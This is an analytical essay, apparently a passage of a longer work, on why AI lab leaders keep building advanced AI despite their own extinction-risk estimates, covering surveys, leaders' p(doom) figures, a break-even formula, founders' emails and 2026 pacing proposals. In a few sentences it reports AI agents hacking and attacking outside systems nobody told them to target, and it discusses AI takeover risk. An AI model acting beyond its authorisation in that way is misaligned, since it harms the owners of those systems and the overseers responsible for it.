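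The timing also matters, since a catastrophe in 2150 wouldn't kill anyone who runs a lab today. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one of the surveys and later regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify the timing, how AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

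Researchers at University College London used an open question instead, asking over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The respondents were far from fixated on existential threats, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about harm that is already happening.

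In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

Individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent but says that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A leader still has to use some guess, because leaving the risk out of the calculation means assuming it is zero.

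### What lab leaders say the odds are

The heads of AI companies and some of their senior colleagues have described the danger in very different terms.

| Who | When | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Reported in June 2025 | As high as 20% | AI destroys the world |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | Reported in June 2025 | "Actually pretty high" | The "underlying risk" that AI destroys humanity |
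| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | July 2026 | No number | AI wipes out humanity |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind executive | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member | November 2026 | "Maybe 20 percent" | Within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally |
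| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takes over, if developers build it as fast as they can |

When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term. He put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The remaining 25 per cent could also include a dictatorship or an attack with engineered diseases, and the head of a rich company might survive either. If only half of the bad outcomes would kill him or leave him with nothing, the risk in a purely selfish calculation would be 12.5 per cent.

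Pichai described himself as an optimist despite the high underlying risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that he expects humanity to be more likely to unite against the danger as it grows. If he is right, the final risk could be much lower than the underlying one. But each leader could then keep racing, believing that someone else will eventually organise that united effort.

Altman thinks AI probably won't kill everyone but didn't rule it out, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that anything more precise than "not zero" would be guesswork. But "not zero" could mean a one-in-a-million risk, which a selfish leader might accept, or a one-in-two risk, which the same leader might refuse.

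Hubinger and Christiano hold senior positions but don't run their companies. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, and Axios reported that he said the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Christiano's two figures come from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The coin flip is his estimate if developers take the fastest and easiest route, while the 20 per cent is his overall estimate for the next year. He also said that the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

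### How much risk people would accept

Many Americans also think a catastrophe is likely. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Fifty-three per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

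A September 2026 poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Asking people whether they fear extinction or want to slow AI down doesn't measure the highest risk they would accept. Someone who wants to slow AI without stopping it presumably thinks it will be worth having once it is safer, but their limit could be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. YouGov's respondents also could not have stopped AI by giving up their chatbots, so using one doesn't show that they accept the danger.

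How much risk people will accept depends partly on what they stand to gain. Axios suggested that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is true of an ordinary flight, because the passenger gains little from it, but Bostrom's heart patient might accept a drug with a 10 per cent chance of killing them. Whether the risk from superintelligence is worth taking for the leader depends on W, the value of a safe win, and on how long they expect to live without superintelligence.

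#### Arthur Compton's limit

Compton's limit of about three in a million for the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959, long after the decision, she published an account of an interview with him.

But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later insisted that ignition had been impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that the hot gas would lose more energy than burning nitrogen in the air would release. This gave them a margin of safety, but there is no obvious way to turn it into a probability like three in a million.

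The main danger was that the physicists had made a mistake, which is a good reason to doubt a figure as low as three in a million. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had misjudged how one of its ingredients would react. Such errors are far more common than three in a million, so Polborn's suggestion of 1 per cent for the risk of igniting the atmosphere seems more realistic, even though the physicists turned out to be right.

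The 10 per cent risk in the AI Impacts survey is more than 33,000 times the limit attributed to Compton and ten times Polborn's figure, so someone who applied either standard to superintelligence would refuse to build it. A purely selfish person has no reason to be so strict, and one who refused any risk above three in a million could hardly drive a car.

### When the estimates change the decision

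The range of stated probabilities matters only for some leaders. The table applies the break-even formula to a purely selfish leader with no rivals, setting S to 1 and D to 0. It treats each probability as the leader's own risk of catastrophe if they build.

| W, value of a safe win | Break-even risk | Risk of 10% | Risk of 25% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
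| 1.2 | 17% | Build | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1.5 | 33% | Build | Build | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3 | 67% | Build | Build | Build | Hold back |
| 35 | 97% | Build | Build | Build | Build |

The 80 per cent column roughly matches the estimate that Alexander reports for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit to warn about AI. A leader who wants only a little more than they already have should hold back at every risk in the table. One who values a safe win at 35, the figure implied by a 1,400-year life, should build at all of them. Whether the risk is 10 or 25 per cent changes the decision only for leaders with a W between about 1.11 and 1.33.

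The total risk matters much less when rivals will build anyway. Suppose three equally matched labs are racing, each leader adds 5 percentage points to the total risk by taking part, and L is 1. If the total risk is 10 per cent, each leader has a 30 per cent chance of a safe win, and racing is worthwhile when W is above 1.17. If the total risk is 50 per cent, the chance of a safe win falls to about 17 per cent, but W still only needs to be above 1.3.

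The added risk affects the W needed more than the total risk does. At a total risk of 25 per cent, doubling the added risk from 5 to 10 points raises the W needed from 1.2 to 1.4, a bigger increase than that from raising the total risk from 10 to 50 per cent. But interviewers ask lab leaders for p(doom), which measures only the total risk.

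## What lab leaders have said and done

When lab leaders give interviews, they are also addressing investors, regulators, recruits and rivals, so they have reasons to choose their words carefully. Their private documents are better evidence of their motives, as are decisions that required them to give something up. Second-hand stories are the weakest evidence, however vivid.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

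Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Musk left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case, Musk v. OpenAI, made many of the founders' emails public.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Of the leader's four payoffs, he had ruled out S and was choosing between W and L. In early 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he thought it would be very bad news if it won.

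By September 2017 the founders were also afraid of each other. They were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money, and Musk wanted initial control of it, which he said would soon be diluted. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email to Musk and Altman. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they thought it unwise to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit.

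These emails are good evidence that the founders really feared a rival's victory, since they weren't writing for the public. The emails are weaker evidence that any founder wanted to rule the world, because Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk and stood to gain influence if he didn't get control.

In January 2026, the court hearing the lawsuit also unsealed parts of Brockman's diary. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively. The entry shows that Brockman thought about getting rich, but it is weak evidence that he would risk his life to do so.

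OpenAI's staff also discussed cooperation that year. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired as an ethics adviser while working at OpenAI. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, but it is consistent with the diary.

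None of these documents shows what the founders would have done if they had expected to die soon. In 2017, superintelligence seemed far away, so they could plan for it without thinking that their next model might kill them.

### What the leaders own and control

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he received none when it restructured in October 2025. Yet OpenAI has raced as hard as any other lab. If money were the main reason for racing, the leaders with the largest shareholdings should be the keenest to race. Altman could still be hoping for shares later, and he has investments in other companies, but status, power or a belief in the mission explains his conduct more easily than money does.

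Musk is at the other extreme. His AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Before that merger, he held about 42 per cent of SpaceX's shares and 79 per cent of the votes, according to its filings with the US communications regulator. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement. Hassabis has no such control at Google DeepMind, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

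Voting control affects how much a leader could achieve by stopping. If Altman refused to build more powerful models, OpenAI's board, which dismissed him in 2023, could replace him with someone who would. The risk he personally adds by continuing might therefore be close to zero, even if the risk OpenAI adds is large. Musk's shareholders would struggle to overrule him, so he has more responsibility for what his company does and less reason to say he has no choice.

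Several leaders have promised to give away much of their wealth. Musk and Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to donate at least half. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders have promised 80 per cent. A founder with shares worth $10 billion would still keep $2 billion after giving away 80 per cent, and would have a great deal of influence over how the other $8 billion was spent. These pledges are therefore better evidence against greed than against a desire for power.

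Altman has also spent money on trying to live longer. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that he had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains. In 2023 it reported that he had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which aims to extend healthy life by ten years. Both suggest that he cares about survival, but for a healthy man in his early forties, that is mostly a reason to build superintelligence later and more safely.

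In its IPO prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus so that investors can't later sue them for hiding something, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though few other companies would include one like it.

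### A resignation and two calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

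Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. Coxon said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. In a post that paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, he described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first".

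Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, according to paddo, and worked on training models, not on safety or strategy. He may have known little about what its leaders wanted. But Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He also said the company was trying its best, so he supported Coxon's account of the danger more than the charge of irresponsibility.

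Umoh describes the choice such employees face using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". They can speak freely if they leave, but they have more influence inside the company if they stay. Coxon left before his first shares had vested. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, which makes his warning more credible.

#### Altman's interview

Three days after Coxon resigned, Altman told Fortune in an hour-long interview that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He called OpenAI's planned IPO "ill-timed" and put it off until at least 2027.

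Altman also said that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that OpenAI couldn't go much further without better ways to understand and control its models. He expected the leading labs to agree on a joint plan, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Earlier that week he had reportedly told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree.

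#### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He argued for slowing down now because AI was speeding up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. His three-step plan was for independent evaluators to work inside each lab, for labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on speed, and for governments to then seek a global agreement. He stressed that "pacing" didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

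On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and objected to private companies deciding the matter for themselves.

Altman backed pacing AI development and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Like Amodei, he distinguished pacing from stopping. He also warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Either fear of living under a rival or concern for everybody's freedom could explain this warning.

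### What happened next

On 29 September the heads of the main American labs met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

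OpenAI announced a range of new products on the same day, including a more independent personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had ignored earlier chances to be careful before it showed caution in September.

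Altman said that OpenAI would stay off the stock market until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Staying private may protect Altman from shareholders who want quick profits, but it didn't mean that OpenAI would race with less money.

A few days later, Altman said the world would have to accept some "bad things" done with AI in return for its benefits, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*).

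On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

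### Which steps depended on rivals?

| Step | Who took or proposed it | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some training runs | OpenAI | No |
| Giving outside evaluators permanent access | Anthropic, and then OpenAI promised the same | No |
| Delaying a stock market flotation | OpenAI | No |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | No |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | No |
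| Making every lab wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | Yes |
| Agreeing on common limits to the speed of progress | Amodei's proposal, with support from Altman | Yes, and some forms need government help |
| Slowing down internationally | Proposals by Amodei and Altman | Yes, including China |

OpenAI's pauses are at least as good evidence of restraint as Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had paused training for two weeks by mid-August, before either leader called for a slowdown, and paused again in September. Altman said labs shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems, and even a purely selfish leader would have wanted to prevent lawsuits and a government crackdown. No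 such incident prompted Anthropic's delay, though protecting its model from thieves also protected its most valuable property.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after he announced it, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The shares may have risen for other reasons, and the company could still lose customers because of the delay. But since Amodei became richer that morning, the announcement doesn't yet show that he would accept a large loss.

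#### How much difference would 14 days make?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He thinks dangerous labs should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He compares Amodei to somebody driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six such waits would delay the disaster by only 84 days.

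The value of waiting 84 days depends on how quickly safety improves. The table starts with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and compares six 14-day waits with six 90-day waits, 90 days being the upper end of the range Amodei proposed for a law. The risks and rates of progress are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in risk | No extra wait | Six waits of 14 days | Six waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
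| 10% | 20% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 17.1% | 7.2% |

A healthy leader in their early forties has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in 84 days, and about a 0.4 per cent chance in 540 days. Without rivals, even a purely selfish leader would therefore choose the longer waits. Amodei's decision to wait only 14 days suggests he is worried about rivals, thinks the remaining risk is small, or both.

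His proposal for a law helps to separate these possibilities. In the same essay, he set Anthropic's wait at 14 days and asked the government to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The danger was the same in both cases, so competition probably explains much of the difference. But asking for a law is easier than obeying one, and nobody can be sure he would welcome it if it came.

Häggström supports a strategy its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Alexander has argued against it, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied to him. Whether stopping makes sense for a selfish leader depends on the added risk and on whether a famous founder's resignation could persuade governments to act.

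### Public explanations

Musk has described his motives more bluntly than most of his rivals. In mid-2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to make the Terminator films real, but had then realised that it would happen with or without him. He could be a spectator or a participant, he said, and "I'd rather be a participant." He also thought AI would most likely be good for humanity but had partly reconciled himself to the chance that it wouldn't be. Even then, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." *If Anyone Builds It* quotes both remarks.

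The two remarks support different parts of a selfish case for racing. If AI is coming anyway, Musk's decision to build adds little to the danger, and he may value taking part more than watching. His wish to be alive to see it happen at most makes catastrophe slightly less bad for him, or gives him a reason to want AI sooner. It isn't a reason to join, because he would see it as a spectator too.

Amodei has described his motives as medical and moral. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years earlier. He moved from biology into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. New cures cannot help his father, so that part of his account suggests concern for other people. His own illness could strengthen both that concern and a selfish wish for better medicine.

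All three men have said that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do. Altman wrote this in 2015, Musk said it in 2025, and Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable" in January 2026. Anyone who believes this has given up on S, which makes racing much easier to justify. Each has also started or helped start a lab, which has helped make the prediction true for the others.

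#### Limits without estimates

To check Altman's and Amodei's decisions, an outsider would need to know how much risk each man thinks there is and how much he would accept. Each has addressed only one of these. Altman has said that a 10 per cent risk is too high, but he has declined to say how high he thinks the risk is. Amodei has given a figure for the chance of disaster but has not said how high it would have to be for him to stop. He wrote that he believes AI can be made safe and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

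Altman and Amodei have therefore not contradicted themselves by continuing. Altman could believe that the risk is 2 per cent, and Amodei could believe that his own company's choices will reduce it to almost nothing. But neither has told the public what would make him stop. A leader who wanted to be held to their word would publish both an estimate of the risk and the level of risk at which they would stop.

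### A story about a 20 per cent chance

The most direct account of a leader accepting a selfish gamble is hearsay. In November 2025 Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, described a conversation with an unnamed co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. According to Harris, the co-founder was considering a gamble with a 20 per cent chance that everyone would die and an 80 per cent chance of utopia, and said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia".

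Harris told the story on an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). Its host, Steven Bartlett, said a friend had told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both men may have heard about the same conversation, so Bartlett's account doesn't necessarily corroborate Harris's. Neither said he was present, and a careless remark could easily have come to sound like a firm decision as people repeated it.

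Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't prove that the co-founder was selfish. A purely selfish leader with no rivals would accept a 20 per cent risk if a safe win were worth at least 1.25 times as much as today's life. A leader who cared about everyone might also accept it if they thought utopia would end disease and poverty for billions. Such a leader would be imposing the gamble on people who never agreed to it, but partly for their benefit.

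Harris also read out a friend's summary of interviews with people at the top of AI companies. When the friend pressed them, they said that AI was inevitable, that digital life would replace biological life, and that this would be good. The friend thought they found it "thrilling to start an exciting fire" and felt that they would die either way. Harris added that some hoped to live forever.

His own theory is that some leaders might even see extinction as an achievement, because they would have created the being that replaced humanity. This raises D in the break-even formula. If W is 1.5 and S is 1, raising D from 0 to 0.2 increases the acceptable risk from 33 to 38 per cent. A leader would have to value that legacy very highly for it to change the decision much.

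Page may have held a view of this kind. According to Musk's account of a quarrel between them, reported in the New York Times, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk was a rival with a grievance, so his account also needs some caution.

### What each explanation predicts

Many of these facts fit more than one explanation of why leaders keep building. The explanations are most useful where they predict different behaviour.

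| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish gamble | Leaders protect their own chance of the prize and accept limits that bind everyone | Promises to give away most of their wealth, if money is the prize |
| "Better us than them" | Leaders accept losses for safety and would help a safer rival | No leading lab has stepped aside for another |
| A race that no one can leave | Leaders do little alone and much more if rivals join them | Several leaders founded the competing labs |
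| Status and excitement | Founders start their own labs and argue over who is in charge | Voluntary delays, unless these bring status too |
| Optimism, or not really believing the danger | Leaders talk calmly about catastrophe and have no detailed plan to avoid it | Costly pauses, if fear of catastrophe caused them |
| Warnings as a business tactic | Leaders start warning when it pays and are less worried in private | They gave warnings long before they had companies to promote |

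#### Are the warnings a business tactic?

Sceptics suggest that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, distract people from smaller harms or win rules that keep competitors out. Alexander answers that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

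Alexander also thinks such a plot would be very stupid. Senator Bernie Sanders used warnings from the people building AI to argue for a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which companies would not want their advertising to encourage.

Coxon reported that executives played down their fears to the press and were more frightened in private. Bartlett said the same of a chief executive he had heard about through a friend. Coxon's account deserves more weight because he had worked at two of the companies. Both accounts also suggest that leaders were not inventing the danger, since leaders who were inventing it should be calmer in private than in public.

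Lab leaders can benefit from warnings they sincerely believe. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs spend time on safety work without giving up commercial advantage. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leading lab ahead. The record therefore rules out the claim that company leaders made up the danger to sell products, but self-interest may still influence which remedies they favour.

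#### Do they believe what they say?

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. They argue that people in AI have become used to far higher risks and tend to be attached to hopeful ideas that haven't been put to a hard test. They give examples of inventors harmed by their own inventions, such as Max Valier, a rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his engine exploded.

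Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders accept the arguments about extinction without feeling that it could happen to them. Altman once said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They find no grief or horror in the remark. It may have been a joke, but they observe that people who were horrified by the danger in 2015 didn't found OpenAI.

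This last point would hold even if most people in the field judged the risk correctly. The people who start labs are likely to be those who see the least danger or most want the prize, so a sensible average opinion among researchers gives little reassurance about them.

We can't tell from a leader's decision to build whether they are knowingly taking a large gamble or haven't faced the danger. With no rivals, a leader who believes the risk is 20 per cent should build if their W is 1.3. A leader who says 20 per cent but really expects 2 per cent should also build, even if their W is only 1.03.

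OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay suggest that their leaders believe at least some of the danger is real. But fear of hacking, theft or lawsuits could explain most of what they did, so their actions are weak evidence that they expect extinction.

#### Could they leave the race?

Competition explains the timing of the leaders' restraint well. They made short delays on their own and asked for longer ones that would bind everybody. This pattern also fits models in which firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

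Competition doesn't explain why lab leaders entered the race. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he feared Google, and founded xAI in 2023 after years of warning about AI. Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each could have campaigned for regulation or joined an existing lab instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that engineers now cite competition with China as a reason for building, although OpenAI's founders didn't when they began.

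A person can also leave the race even when their company can't. Coxon left, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. A chief executive who resigned might be replaced by someone worse, but would at least stop contributing personally.

#### Ambition or altruism?

An ambitious person would found a new lab, but so would an altruist who trusted nobody else. The 2017 emails are similarly ambiguous. Musk's demand for control and Altman's interest in being chief executive could have come from vanity or from a sincere belief that the wrong person in charge would be a disaster. Many people probably have both motives and couldn't say which is stronger.

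Amodei's theory of how to make AI safer makes it even harder to tell a selfish leader from an altruistic one. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which other labs copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An altruist who accepts the theory should therefore try to win, which a selfish leader would want to do anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those choices count in his favour, but a company with a reputation for safety can also profit from them.

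OpenAI's 2018 charter provides a better test of a leader's motives. In it, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A selfish leader who wanted power would hate to keep that promise, but an altruist, or a leader who wanted only to live longer, should be glad to. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic, which says that safety comes first. OpenAI's leaders may think that their own lab is safer, or that nobody is close enough yet, and the charter leaves that judgement to them. A leader who handed their staff and computing power to a rival would provide much stronger evidence of altruism than any essay, especially if they also gave up their own position.
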